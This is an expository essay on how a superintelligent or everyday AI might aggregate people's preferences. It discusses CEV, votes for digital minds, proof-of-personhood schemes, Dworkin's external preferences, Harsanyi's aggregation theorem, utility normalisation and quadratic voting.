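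Dai didn't think a patch would be enough, and meant the story as evidence against preference utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences. Dai took this to be the philosophy behind CEV. Another reader went further and suspected that any ethical theory that counts people will fail once minds can split and merge. That seems too strong while minds can't yet do either. Sharing votes among copies and setting a cut-off date would stop Dr. Evil, though both defences could treat newly created minds badly.

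### Standing for digital minds

Shulman and Bostrom argue that excluding digital minds altogether could be a serious wrong. They suggest that two beings with the same abilities and conscious experience have the same moral status, whether they run on neurons or silicon and however they came to exist. An accurate upload of a person would then matter as much as the person. They also ask whether privileging humans over such minds would be like a doctrine of racial supremacy. In their 2023 work, they warn against a digital equivalent of factory farming.

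Giving every digital mind an equal vote could be disastrous for humans. Digital minds would soon be an enormous majority, with control over taxes, welfare payments and property law. Equal payments would cause trouble even if humans kept control. Suppose a government fund pays 8 billion people \$10,000 each. If 8 trillion digital minds become eligible and the fund stays the same size, everyone gets about \$10, which might be enough for a digital mind to live on but not a human.

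Digital minds could have stronger claims than humans through their numbers, but also because each might get far more wellbeing from the same resources. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that the original paper conflates one mind outweighing a human with many minds outweighing humanity together. Equal votes prevent the first, even if the mind enjoys life a thousand times as much as a person, but they still give a thousand ordinary minds a thousand votes. They also encourage people to make the cheapest minds that qualify for a vote, which may be the simplest.

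Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, societies must either change one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds. Regulators could require permits, or make creators post a bond to cover a new mind's needs. Bostrom and Shulman would also allow limits on the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, even though the copies have the same moral status as other minds. Such limits remove the incentive to make the copies, but penalise them for something their creators did.

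For resources, Shulman and Bostrom put numbers on Bostrom's idea that humans could do well with a small share. They suggest giving 99.99% to the digital minds that benefit most and 0.01% to humans. Someone who wants the largest possible total of wellbeing loses only about 0.01% compared with giving those minds everything, and humans might still get more than 90% of what they would want from having everything. The 2023 work tentatively suggests some minimums for humans:

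- a fantastically good life for everyone
- at least one quadrillionth of the accessible universe's resources for each person
- a significant share of those resources, such as 10%, for existing humanity as a whole

The authors think the case gets weaker further down the list. The amounts also differ greatly. Giving 8.2 billion people a quadrillionth each takes less than a thousandth of one percent of the total.

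If digital minds have most of the votes, they could later vote to take the humans' share. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to keep the arrangement. Humans would then be using Dr. Evil's method for a better purpose. They recognise that building minds to consent may be wrong, but point out that programmers have to give a new mind some preferences, and there may be no natural default. The humans' share would be safer as a right that no majority could vote away. Such a right would limit what equal votes can decide, but it would avoid creating voters just to win.

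### Proof of personhood today

Uploading a person isn't possible yet, but anyone can run thousands of chatbots that pass for different people. If an AI company polled the public online and counted each account once, someone with ten thousand accounts would have ten thousand votes. Proof-of-personhood schemes try to make sure that a real human is behind each account and nobody can register twice.

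The best-known scheme is World, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded. Nusca (2026), in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, describes how it works. A person visits an Orb, a device that photographs their irises, which are different in everyone. The system encrypts the record so that the company can't read it, and keeps no central database of individuals. The person can later prove who they are with an app and their phone's camera.

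The scheme has grown despite resistance. In January 2025, Brazil's data protection authority stopped World from paying people for iris scans, and in May 2025 a Kenyan court ordered the company to delete Kenyans' biometric data. Dina (2026), in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*, reports that by July 2026 the system was expanding across Zoom, Docusign, Okta and Tinder. In October, World announced that several financial firms, including Bain Capital, were adopting its technology, as was Zoom, where verified people will have a blue badge on calls. Singal (2026), in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, reports that World also launched tools for banks and for verifying AI agents.

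Companies have adopted these tools mainly to prevent fraud, and a fair vote would require more. A verified person could sell their login or let an AI agent answer for them. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) notes that app users still have to visit an Orb to prove they are human. A vote that relied on the Orb would therefore exclude people who live far from one or who don't want a company to scan their eyes. It would also exclude digital minds, which have no irises, even if no one had decided that they shouldn't count.

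## Which of a person's preferences to enter

An AI that knows it is dealing with one real human, registered once, still has to find out what that person wants. It could go by what the person says (stated preferences) or what their behaviour suggests (revealed preferences), or it could try to work out what they would want after careful reflection (idealised preferences). These often conflict, so one person can supply several different inputs.

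### Words, behaviour and reflection

Suppose sixty of the hundred people who share a hundred cars drive fast. Twenty of the sixty are like Baum's environmentalist and say on a questionnaire that they should drive slowly. With one vote each, fast cars win by 60 to 40 if the AI goes by how people drive, and slow cars win by the same margin if it goes by the questionnaire.

Preferences about time vary even more. An AI that used a discount rate of $r$ a year would multiply a benefit $t$ years away by

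$$\frac{1}{(1+r)^t}.$$

Discount rates in the 41 studies that Baum cites range from −6% to infinity. At −6%, a benefit 50 years away counts for 22 times as much as the same benefit today, while at an infinite rate it counts for nothing. Part of this range reflects differences in what people were valuing, such as money or health, but the choice of method could still decide whether a superintelligence gives abundant resources to the people now alive or demands large sacrifices from them for the distant future.

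Designers could pick whichever method of measuring preferences gives the results they like. Baum compares this to a nudge, as when a state makes organ donation the default but lets people opt out. But a designer who chooses a questionnaire because it leads to greener cars is making an ethical decision for everybody, which consulting people was supposed to avoid. Designers could let each person choose how the AI measures their preferences, but many people would stick with the default, which the designers also choose.

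The case for idealised preferences is that people make mistakes. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, the economist John Harsanyi distinguishes manifest preferences, which show in behaviour, from true preferences, which a person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a good state of mind for choosing. Harsanyi thinks it absurd that we should be as obliged to satisfy someone's utterly unreasonable wants as their reasonable ones. But the person's own preferences remain the final test, so the AI may correct the environmentalist only by her own standards. Supporters of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) also hope that reflection would remove contradictions like hers.

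Baum's main counterexample is the philosopher David Benatar, who believes that bringing people into existence can harm them but can't benefit them, and concludes that nobody should have children. If everyone acted on this, humanity would die out after the present generation. Benatar presumably didn't want that before thinking hard about it, so Baum concludes that in this case idealising made someone's values worse.

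Benatar would say that it made them better. Calling the result worse assumes that common sense is right, and supporters of idealisation think reflection should sometimes overrule common sense. Still, the example shows that idealising can substantially change what a person wants. If people like Benatar are rare, equal weighting limits their effect, since each is one person in eight billion. Idealising would be much more dangerous if reflection led most people to conclusions they would now find appalling. Baum says that perhaps nobody yet knows how common such cases are.

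It also matters whether people reflect alone or together. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to extrapolate people as if they "had grown up farther together", partly because he expected company to make them nicer. Baum replies that groups also suffer from groupthink and favour their own members, and that people working largely alone produced much of the best moral philosophy. Group reflection also makes equal weight harder to define. If ten people deliberate and one persuades the other nine, the AI counts ten preferences equally, although they all came from one person.

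Idealising preferences is easiest to defend when it corrects mistakes of fact. Hardly anyone who wants a diamond but asks for the wrong box would complain if the AI gave them the box that contains it. Idealising is harder to defend when it replaces someone's values, because the result may then depend on how long the reflection lasts, who else takes part and how the AI deals with any remaining contradictions.

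### Preferences about what other people get

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which are about the goods and opportunities a person gets, from external preferences, which are about what other people get. Chang's *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000) quotes Dworkin's example of a white applicant to a law school that excludes Black students. The applicant might favour segregation because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he has contempt for Black people, which is an external one. Preferences based on affection can also be external, such as wanting members of one's own group to do well.

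Dworkin argued that counting external preferences is a form of double counting. Suppose a town can afford either a theatre or a pool, and 55 people would use the theatre while 45 would use the pool. If everyone votes for what they would use, the theatre wins. But if ten theatre-goers vote for the pool because they think swimmers deserve more, the pool wins by 55 to 45.

Now 55 votes support the 45 swimmers' wish to swim, or about 1.2 per swimmer, even though nobody voted twice. The 55 theatre-goers' wish for a theatre has only about 0.8 votes per theatre-goer. Dworkin objects that this makes a person's chance of getting what they want depend on how much others like or respect them.

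The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving out external preferences undercounts the people who hold them. The AI would record the ten theatre-goers as wanting the theatre, even though they considered the question and chose the pool. Hart's reply seems to answer the charge of double counting. Dworkin later said he had meant "double counting" as a summary of his argument, not as the argument itself.

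Dworkin's deeper argument is that a rule based on treating everyone's preferences equally can't be neutral towards an external preference that it should treat them unequally. A Nazi, for example, wants Jews to have fewer of their preferences satisfied because they are Jews. Chang doesn't think counting the Nazi's preference is strictly a contradiction, since a utilitarian could believe that Nazism is false, try to talk people out of it and still count their satisfaction. But then the best policy would depend partly on how popular a false theory is.

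To protect minorities of every size, an AI would have to give hateful preferences zero weight rather than just discount them. Suppose persecution takes 1,000 units of utility from each victim and gives 1 to each supporter, and the AI counts the supporters' gain at a hundredth of its value. Their gain still outweighs the victims' loss if there are more than 100,000 supporters for each victim. In a country with 80 million supporters, the AI would allow the persecution of nearly 800 people.

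Harsanyi would give zero weight to "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice", even if they survive reflection. In his view, our moral commitments to other people rest on goodwill, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help them hurt another out of malice. Someone with malicious wishes stays in the moral community, "but not with his whole personality". The AI could therefore give that person equal weight while excluding some of their preferences. Harsanyi originally kept people's special concern for family and friends, but Chang reports that he later agreed with Dworkin on excluding all external preferences, including altruistic ones.

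Ignoring external preferences would remove the protection people give to anyone who can't speak for themselves. In the earlier example of factory farming, the farms closed only because three people in a hundred cared so much about the animals. If the AI ignored their concern, the farms would stay open. It would also ignore a parent's wish for a better school and anyone's hope that people born in 2400 will have a habitable planet. CEV relies on such concern to protect animals and future people, so it can't ignore external preferences.

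Double counting isn't a problem for a hen without a vote, because when someone speaks up for her, her interests count once instead of not at all. A designer could therefore ignore external preferences about people who have standing and keep those that help beings who don't. The exception has to be limited to preferences that help. Otherwise, if artificial people had no standing, the AI would have to count other people's wishes to own and hurt them. Harsanyi's exclusion would block some of those wishes, but perhaps not those of an owner who mistreats artificial people for profit, without malice.

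Dworkin's rule also has odd results for people who apply their morals to their own lives. Some people consume very little so that others can have more, and some enjoy recycling because they believe it is right. Dworkin would ignore both preferences because they depend on external ones. Chang objects that this would give a planner reason to make the first group consume more and the second recycle less. Chang would count moral convictions about one's own life and ignore them only when they concern how others should live. An environmentalist's wish to drive slowly would count, but her moral disapproval of other people's driving wouldn't.

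People's motives are often mixed, however. Someone who opposes a homeless shelter on their street may be worried about noise, dislike homeless people, or both, and may not know how much each reason matters. A questionnaire is unlikely to separate these motives.

### A duty to punish heretics

Thomas Cederborg, who spotted the problem with using a lottery as the fallback for a negotiation, describes a man named Bob who wants to hurt others, though not necessarily out of malice. Bob sincerely believes that anything as powerful as a superintelligence has a duty to punish heretics. He would consider an AI that didn't punish them unethical, and he would rather have no AI than let an unethical one decide the fate of the world. Dave is a heretic and strongly objects to being punished.

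One proposed repair to the lottery would allow the AI to make only Pareto improvements, changes that leave some people better off and nobody worse off, by their own standards, than if there were no AI. This rules out punishing Dave, since that would make him worse off, but it also rules out leaving him alone, since that makes things worse by Bob's standards. No action by the AI satisfies both men, so one such pair among billions of people is enough to prevent the AI from doing anything.

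A critic replied that even fanatics can usually be bought off. Suppose a machine can make 20 cakes for nine heretics and one fanatic. The fanatic gains one unit of utility for each cake he gets and loses one for each cake a heretic gets. If he gets 11 cakes and each heretic gets one, he is 2 units better off and everyone gains. This works for fanatics who will trade, and people with opposed religious views trade all the time. But Bob won't trade, because no amount of cake makes an unethical AI acceptable to him. He can tolerate unpunished heretics today because there is no all-powerful AI neglecting its duty to punish them.

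The critic also thought that Bob might change his mind after extrapolation, and gave only about a 20% chance that people like him would rule out every Pareto improvement. Cederborg answered that everyone like Bob would have to change, and that Bob's view combines fairly ordinary moral feelings, such as the idea that failing in a serious duty makes someone a bad person. The 20% estimate looks too low with eight billion people to extrapolate.

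Requiring everyone to gain gives external preferences enormous power. If the AI adds up preferences, each person has one eight-billionth of the weight, but if everyone has to gain, one person who won't compromise can stop the whole project. People who are slightly more flexible could demand large concessions in return for their consent.

The designers could remove Bob's veto by considering only how people's own lives go. Bob would get better medicine and a longer life, so he would gain no matter what happened to Dave. But this would also remove the veto of someone who would rather have no AI than one that tortures animals. Both people object to what the AI does to others, and neither would drop the objection in exchange for personal benefits. To listen to one and ignore the other, the designers would have to decide whose morality is better.

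### Preferences shaped by hardship

People who have never had much may stop wanting more. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have written about these adaptive preferences, which adjust to what is available. The hens that at first chose a cage over an outdoor run may have been a simple case.

Suppose two villages of the same size ask an AI for healthcare funding. One has always had a hospital and asks for \$9 million a year. The other has never had one, has learned to live with illness, and asks for \$1 million a year. If the AI gives each village what it asks for, it respects everyone's stated preferences equally but leaves the second village with a ninth as much funding as the first.

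Better information would help if the second village doesn't know that doctors can treat its diseases. But *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes learning from adapting to an oppressive or addictive environment, and adapting doesn't make a person's preferences better informed. A woman raised to believe that daughters shouldn't study may know exactly what a university offers and still not want to go. The AI could ask what she would want if she had grown up elsewhere, but that upbringing would have shaped her preferences too.

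Overriding a person's stated preferences is also risky. A monk may want as few possessions as someone who has given up hope of having more, and the AI can't distinguish them by their preferences alone. It would have to check whether each had real alternatives. Where people can safely try an alternative, the AI could let them do so before recording what they prefer. It also shouldn't get credit for satisfying preferences that it has manipulated, since the easiest way to please people might be to make them want less.

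### Agreed norms instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that AI developers should stop treating preferences as the target for an AI to maximise. People form preferences from their values, the norms around them and their reasons for acting, so preferences are useful as evidence about those things. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that the people affected agree on norms for each role an AI plays. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should help its user without manipulating them or harming others.

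This would be a change for the field. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, found that most leave values undefined and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that some current training already depends on norms, even if its developers describe it differently. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model on those judgments. Raters often judge which answer is more helpful or less harmful, rather than which one they would enjoy. Someone can find a cruel joke funny and still rate it as harmful.

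Equal weighting can work badly for such judgments. If most raters don't recognise an antisemitic trope, counting all ratings equally may teach the model that the trope is harmless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing raters from the people most directly affected, partly because they tend to know more about the harm. These raters would have more say in judging harm, but their interests needn't count for more than anyone else's.

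Norms can also protect people from a majority's wishes. Most users might say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would still consider giving copyright holders a veto, either out of respect for their claims or because everyone might support the veto once they understood its costs and benefits.

For ordinary AI products, this approach avoids many problems of measuring preferences. The environmentalist's car can obey the speed limit and let her choose a speed below it, without working out what she truly wants. People who disagree about what makes a good life may still agree that a car should stop at red lights.

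People may not agree on everything, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that developers could use norms people would hypothetically agree to, which would avoid a lot of negotiation. They add that where an AI hardly affects outsiders, each group can run its own AI. Where AIs could do serious harm to others, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that people will at least negotiate minimum safety standards. They also think agreeing on norms will be easier than agreeing on how to compare everyone's preferences.

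This is plausible for cars and chatbots. It is less helpful for a superintelligence that decides the world's future, because no group could run its own. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't think anyone should build a single AI to maximise humanity's combined preferences, partly because it would concentrate so much power. If someone built one anyway, Bob would still want a norm that heretics be punished. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour norms that nobody could reasonably reject, which might rule his out, but only if someone first decides that Bob is being unreasonable. Hens and people born in 2400 can't negotiate, so they would again depend on proxies or on the concern of those who can.

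## Whether strong preferences count for more

An AI that knows what each person wants still has to decide whether to count only how many people favor each option or to let people who care a lot outvote a larger number who care a little. Counting only the number of people is simple and gives nobody a reason to exaggerate how much they care. But it would let 51 people who want to save a minute on their commute put a road through the homes of the other 49.

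Stronger preferences count for more under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), so in Yudkowsky's example, 10% of humanity with strong, clear preferences might outweigh 60% with weak, muddled ones. A preference is muddled if it contradicts itself, as when someone wouldn't want a banana if they got one but would complain if they didn't. Strength comes from "stronger emotions or more settled philosophy", which don't always go together. A football fan may feel more strongly about tonight's match than a lifelong pacifist feels about war, although the pacifist's view is far more settled. Yudkowsky calls his measure of muddle ad hoc, and he gives no formula for comparing the strength of different people's preferences.

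### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding up utilities is a theorem from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Applied to an AI serving a fixed group of people, it has three assumptions:

1. Each person's preferences follow expected utility theory. This means that each outcome has a number, and the person prefers whichever gamble has the higher average, weighting each outcome by its probability.
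2. The AI's preferences follow expected utility theory too.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is the AI.

It follows that the AI ranks everything by a weighted sum of people's utilities,

$$W = w_1u_1 + w_2u_2 + \dots + w_nu_n.$$

These assumptions allow some weights to be zero or negative. Making them all positive also requires the Pareto principle, under which the AI prefers any gamble that is better for someone and worse for nobody.

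In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) explain the proof with an example about fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so each has a scale on which a coconut is 0 and a banana is 1. Suppose Ann is indifferent between an apple and a gamble with a 70% chance of a banana and a 30% chance of a coconut, so an apple is worth 0.7 to her. Suppose also that a strawberry is worth 0.6 to Bob. The AI's scale runs from 0, when both get coconuts, to 1, when both get bananas.

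Suppose an AI can toss one of two coins. With the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. With the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. With either coin, Ann has a 50% chance of an apple and Bob has a 50% chance of a strawberry. Neither of them minds which coin the AI tosses, so the AI must be indifferent too. The value of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry must therefore equal the value of giving only Ann her apple plus the value of giving only Bob his strawberry.

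When Bob gets a coconut regardless, only Ann's outcome varies, so the AI has to follow her scale. It values her apple at $0.7w$, where $w$ is the value it puts on her getting a banana while Bob gets a coconut. By the same reasoning, Bob's strawberry is worth $0.6v$, and the two together are worth $0.7w + 0.6v$.

An AI that doesn't use fixed weights can choose something that everyone thinks is worse. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* concludes that people who dislike adding up utilities had "better learn to like it". In an example from a comment on the post, a woman gets 10 units of utility from a cure for prostate cancer and 15 from a cure for breast cancer, while a man gets 100 and 150. Both would choose the breast cancer cure. But suppose the AI doubles the woman's weight on breast cancer and the man's on prostate cancer, which sounds fair because those diseases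 mostly affect them. The prostate cancer cure now scores 10 + 200 = 210 and the breast cancer cure scores 30 + 150 = 180, so the AI chooses the cure that neither of them prefers.

A penalty for inequality can have the same effect. Suppose a coin toss would give one of two people 10 and the other 0, while a safe option would give each of them 4. Both prefer the toss because it gives each an average of 5, and these numbers already reflect any dislike of risk. An AI that adds up the two amounts and subtracts 0.3 for every point of difference between them scores the toss at 7 and the safe option at 8, so it overrules both people.

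Some philosophers think the AI would be right to do so. They accept the Pareto principle when outcomes are certain, but not when they depend on a gamble. The two people don't know who will lose the toss, but the AI knows that somebody will end up with nothing.

The second assumption is also doubtful, because an AI that adds up utilities never has a reason to prefer a fair lottery. Another comment on the post imagines one agent who wants nearly all of the universe turned into paperclips and another who wants staples. Each would have a 30% chance of winning a fight. Both would accept a coin toss, which gives each a 50% chance, but neither would accept certain defeat. Paperclips, staples and the coin toss all have a total utility of 1. A reader suggested tossing the coin first and then building the winner's AI. The commenter found this unsatisfying because the agents would have to work out the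 fair solution themselves, and the AI would only carry it out.

A designer who makes a small exception for fairness will still be close to Harsanyi's formula. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) proves that if a rule breaks the Pareto conditions by at most a fixed amount, it differs from some weighted sum by at most half that amount.

### Why the theorem doesn't say what equal weights are

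Suppose three people have to choose between options A, B and C, and report these utilities.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Person 3 | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| **Sum of the raw numbers** | **100** | 94 | 20 |
| **Sum after scaling each person from 0 to 1** | 1 | **2.2** | 2 |
| **First choices** | 1 | 0 | **2** |

The raw sum picks A, the scaled sum picks B, and a majority vote picks C. Each method arguably treats the three people equally.

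Harsanyi's theorem is compatible with all three choices. If persons 2 and 3 each have $k$ times the weight of person 1, the totals are $100$ for A, $80 + 14k$ for B and $20k$ for C. A wins if $k$ is below about 1.4, C wins if it is above about 13.3, and B wins in between. Because the units are arbitrary, setting $k$ to 1 may not weight the three people equally. Person 1 may really care ten times as much, or may just use larger numbers to express preferences of the same strength.

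The weights don't matter when one option is better for everybody, because any positive weights will favour it. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, propose that AI systems follow the rankings on which a society agrees, or nearly agrees. They accept that this leaves many choices open. It doesn't settle the choice between A, B and C, because people disagree about how to rank each pair.

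Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show what would settle the weights. Suppose we can already compare how well off different people are, and we think it doesn't matter who is at which level. Then Ann at level 3 and Bob at level 8 is exactly as good as Ann at 8 and Bob at 3. For the sums to match, moving from 3 to 8 must add the same amount for each of them, so they must have the same scale and the same weight. But this argument requires comparing well-being between people, and the three-person table doesn't include such comparisons.

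Some writers have tried to supply a common unit for comparing people's scales. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends such comparisons using an idea from the economist Francis Edgeworth, the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive. Each such increase would count as one unit for everybody. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that a more sensitive person would then gain more from the same rise in income. Someone who can tell apart 200 levels of comfort would count for more than someone who can tell apart 100, which is fair only if the first person's life actually varies twice as much.

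Harsanyi thought the theorem supported a kind of utilitarianism even without such comparisons. *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* defends this view by treating the weights as constants that convert between units, like those in physics, and not as plain numbers. On that reading it is hard to see what "equal weights" could mean, because the constants for Ann and Bob convert different units and so can't be equal, just as a metre can't equal a kilogram.

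The economist Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in the theorem might not measure wellbeing either. Suppose utility is the square root of wellbeing. Two people at 5 then have a total utility of about 4.5, while one at 10 and one at 0 have about 3.2, although total wellbeing is the same. The AI would then give priority to people who are worse off, which Bentham's maxim doesn't ask for. Greaves (2017) defends Harsanyi in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe Greaves's view, amounts of wellbeing may be indeterminate until we define them, and we can choose the definition that makes them match utility.

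### Putting everyone on the same scale

Range normalisation sets each person's worst option to 0 and best option to 1, as in the table, so people count equally in the sense that everyone has the same gap between their best and worst options. Adding up the results is called relative utilitarianism. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens showed in *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999) that it is the only rule satisfying a set of conditions that weaken those in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem.

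Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord prefer variance normalisation, which they defend in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons* (2020). This method divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, so that everyone's utilities have the same spread across all the options.

Suppose there are ten options. Ines loves one of them and is indifferent between the other nine. Omar likes five and dislikes five. After range normalisation, the gap between good and bad is 1 for both of them, but Omar has a stake in 25 of the 45 possible pairs of options, while Ines has a stake in only nine. Variance normalisation compensates by widening her gap to about 3.3 and his to 2, so that the squared gaps, added up over all the pairs, come to 100 for each of them. Range normalisation therefore equalises the most that a person can have at stake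 in any one choice, while variance normalisation equalises something closer to their stake in a typical choice.

Variance normalisation depends on how the AI lists the options. If it lists Ines's favourite five times, in colours that make no difference to anyone, the ten options become 14 and her gap shrinks from 3.3 to 2.1. Such duplicates don't affect range normalisation.

But adding an option that will not be chosen can change the result of both methods. Suppose the three people are also offered D, which is worth 101 to person 1 and −90 to each of the others. D is so bad for persons 2 and 3 that the differences between their other options are tiny compared with their full range. After range normalisation, A scores 2.79, B 2.73, C 2 and D 1.

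| Method | What everyone has equally | Choice from A, B, C | Choice after adding D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | One vote | C | C |
| Raw sum | The same multiplier | A | A |
| Range normalisation | The gap from worst to best | B | A |
| Variance normalisation | The spread across options | B | A |

Person 1 therefore gains from having D on the list even though D loses badly. The AI could avoid this by always scaling preferences over one fixed list of all possible outcomes. But each person's influence would then depend heavily on how they rate the extremes on that list. Suppose one person thinks heaven is as good as hell is bad, and another thinks hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good. With hell at 0 and heaven at 1, the gap between heaven and an empty universe is 0.5 for the first person and about 0.01 for the second. The first would have about fifty times as much say over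 whether to create heaven, only because the second thinks hell is so much worse relative to heaven.

Adding options can also make strong preferences count for more. With only two options, everyone's utilities become 0 and 1, so both kinds of normalisation reduce to a majority vote. If the hundred people who share self-driving cars can choose only between fast and slow, the sixty who want fast cars win, however little they care. With a third option of having no car, the sixty might rate fast at 10, slow at 9 and no car at 0, while the forty might rate slow at 10, fast at 8 and no car at 0. Once these ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the sixty would gain 60 × 0.1 = 6 from fast cars and the forty would lose 40 × 0.2 = 8, so the cars go slowly.

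"No car" is a fair yardstick only if losing the car is about equally bad for both groups. It would probably be worse for the sixty if the forty live near a train station and they don't. So normalisation still relies on an interpersonal comparison, because it assumes that some gap or spread is the same size for everyone, and nobody has checked that.

### Utility monsters and sacred values

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined utility monsters, beings who gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. An AI that maximizes total utility would have to give such a monster everything. Person 1 is a milder case, and gets A even though it is the last choice of the other two.

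Normalisation keeps the utility monster from dominating by scaling down its utilities until it counts for as much as anyone else. One way to do this, suggested in the post on Harsanyi and CEV, is to multiply its utilities by a small number, which Harsanyi's theorem allows. But if the monster really does feel ten times as much as everyone else, this treats its agony as ordinary discomfort, which Bentham wouldn't have considered equal treatment.

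For ordinary people, the error from normalisation is probably tolerable. If a cancer patient and a neighbour both place dying near the bottom of their scales, treatment moves the patient a long way up, while a nicer waiting room hardly moves the neighbour. The patient's preference therefore counts for more without a special scale. Normalisation does worse when beings differ in how much they can feel. If a shrimp's utilities run from 0 to 1, it has the same range as a person, and any estimate of how much less it feels is lost.

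Sacred values raise a different difficulty, because people who hold them won't trade what they hold sacred for any amount of anything else. For example, someone might refuse a cure for their own illness if it came with a one-in-a-trillion chance that a holy site would be destroyed. Expected utility theory assumes that some chance is small enough to accept, so no finite number describes how much this person cares about the site. If the AI uses infinity instead, one believer outweighs the rest of humanity, and when two believers disagree, the AI has to subtract infinity from infinity, which is undefined.

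Range normalisation gives a more reasonable answer. It scores an outcome for the believer as 1 if the site survives and 0 if it doesn't, and nothing else measurably changes the score. The believer therefore has one person's full weight on the site and almost none on roads, schools or the speed of cars.

Some people who claim a sacred value will still accept certain trades. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that people who are outraged at trading something sacred for money may accept the trade if someone describes it as a choice between two sacred things. For *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007), Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues asked Israeli settlers and Palestinian refugees about possible peace deals. Among people who held the disputed issues sacred, adding money to a deal increased opposition, while a symbolic concession from the other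 side reduced it. An AI that tested people's commitment by offering them money would therefore misjudge many of them.

### Giving everyone the same budget

Another way to let strength of preference count, without comparing people, is to give everyone an equal amount of influence to use where they choose, like the equal shares in Arbital's scenario.

In quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl did most to develop, each person can buy several votes on the same issue, but

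$$\text{cost of } v \text{ votes} = v^2 \text{ credits}.$$

In quadratic voting, one vote on an issue takes 1 credit, two take 4 and ten take 100. If every vote took 1 credit, people would do best to put all their votes on the one issue where they had most to gain. Because each extra vote on an issue takes more credits than the last, they have a reason to spread their votes out. Someone who cares twice as much about parks as about parking should buy twice as many votes on parks, if a vote is equally likely to change either result.

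Suppose the hundred car owners also vote on where the cars should park, and each has 100 credits. Each of the sixty who want fast cars spends 36 credits on speed and 64 on parking. Each of the forty who want slow cars spends all 100 on speed. The sixty cast 60 × 6 = 360 votes for fast cars and the forty cast 40 × 10 = 400 for slow ones, so the forty win on speed but have no credits left to vote on parking.

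With a budget of 100 credits, a person whose utilities at stake on the issues are $u_1, u_2, \dots, u_m$ should buy

$$v_j = \frac{10\,u_j}{\sqrt{u_1^2 + u_2^2 + \dots + u_m^2}}$$

votes on issue $j$. Multiplying all the utilities by five changes none of the votes, so a utility monster gets no more influence than anyone else. Someone with a single sacred value can buy ten votes on it and no more. The formula also shows that a budget is another kind of normalisation. It is close to the variance method, because everyone's squared votes add up to 100.

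Equal budgets don't account for how much a person needs. A refugee who needs a home, medicine, a visa and a school place can cast five votes on each, while a contented neighbour who cares only about the trees on the street can cast ten on the trees. Budgets also work only when there is more than one issue, because with a single issue everybody spends everything on it and the majority wins as usual. The original version of quadratic voting used money, which lets people show how much they care compared with others but also gives the rich more votes.

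In 2019 the Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used quadratic voting to rank 107 spending bills, with 100 tokens each. A bill on equal pay came first. The vote showed that busy politicians can use the system, but not that the ranking reflected how much they cared. Ti-Chung Cheng and colleagues tested that more directly in *"I can show what I really like."* (2021), comparing quadratic voting with ordinary rating scales in two online experiments and checking people's answers against choices with real consequences. Quadratic votes matched those choices better, as long as people had enough credits.

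Storable votes, proposed by the economist Alessandra Casella, are simpler. Each voter gets one vote for each decision and can save it for a later one. In *Minorities and Storable Votes* (2008), Casella, Thomas Palfrey and Raymond Riezman ran laboratory experiments in which a minority could save its votes for the decisions it cared about most. The minority sometimes won, mostly when it cared a lot and the majority cared little, and total payoffs either rose or fell only slightly. The experimenters had set each payoff, so they could check this in a way that nobody can in a real election.

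### What answers to simple questions reveal

Developers who use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) often don't record who made each comparison. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that if each person makes only one comparison, developers can't distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing preferences, because each answer gets half of the votes in both cases.

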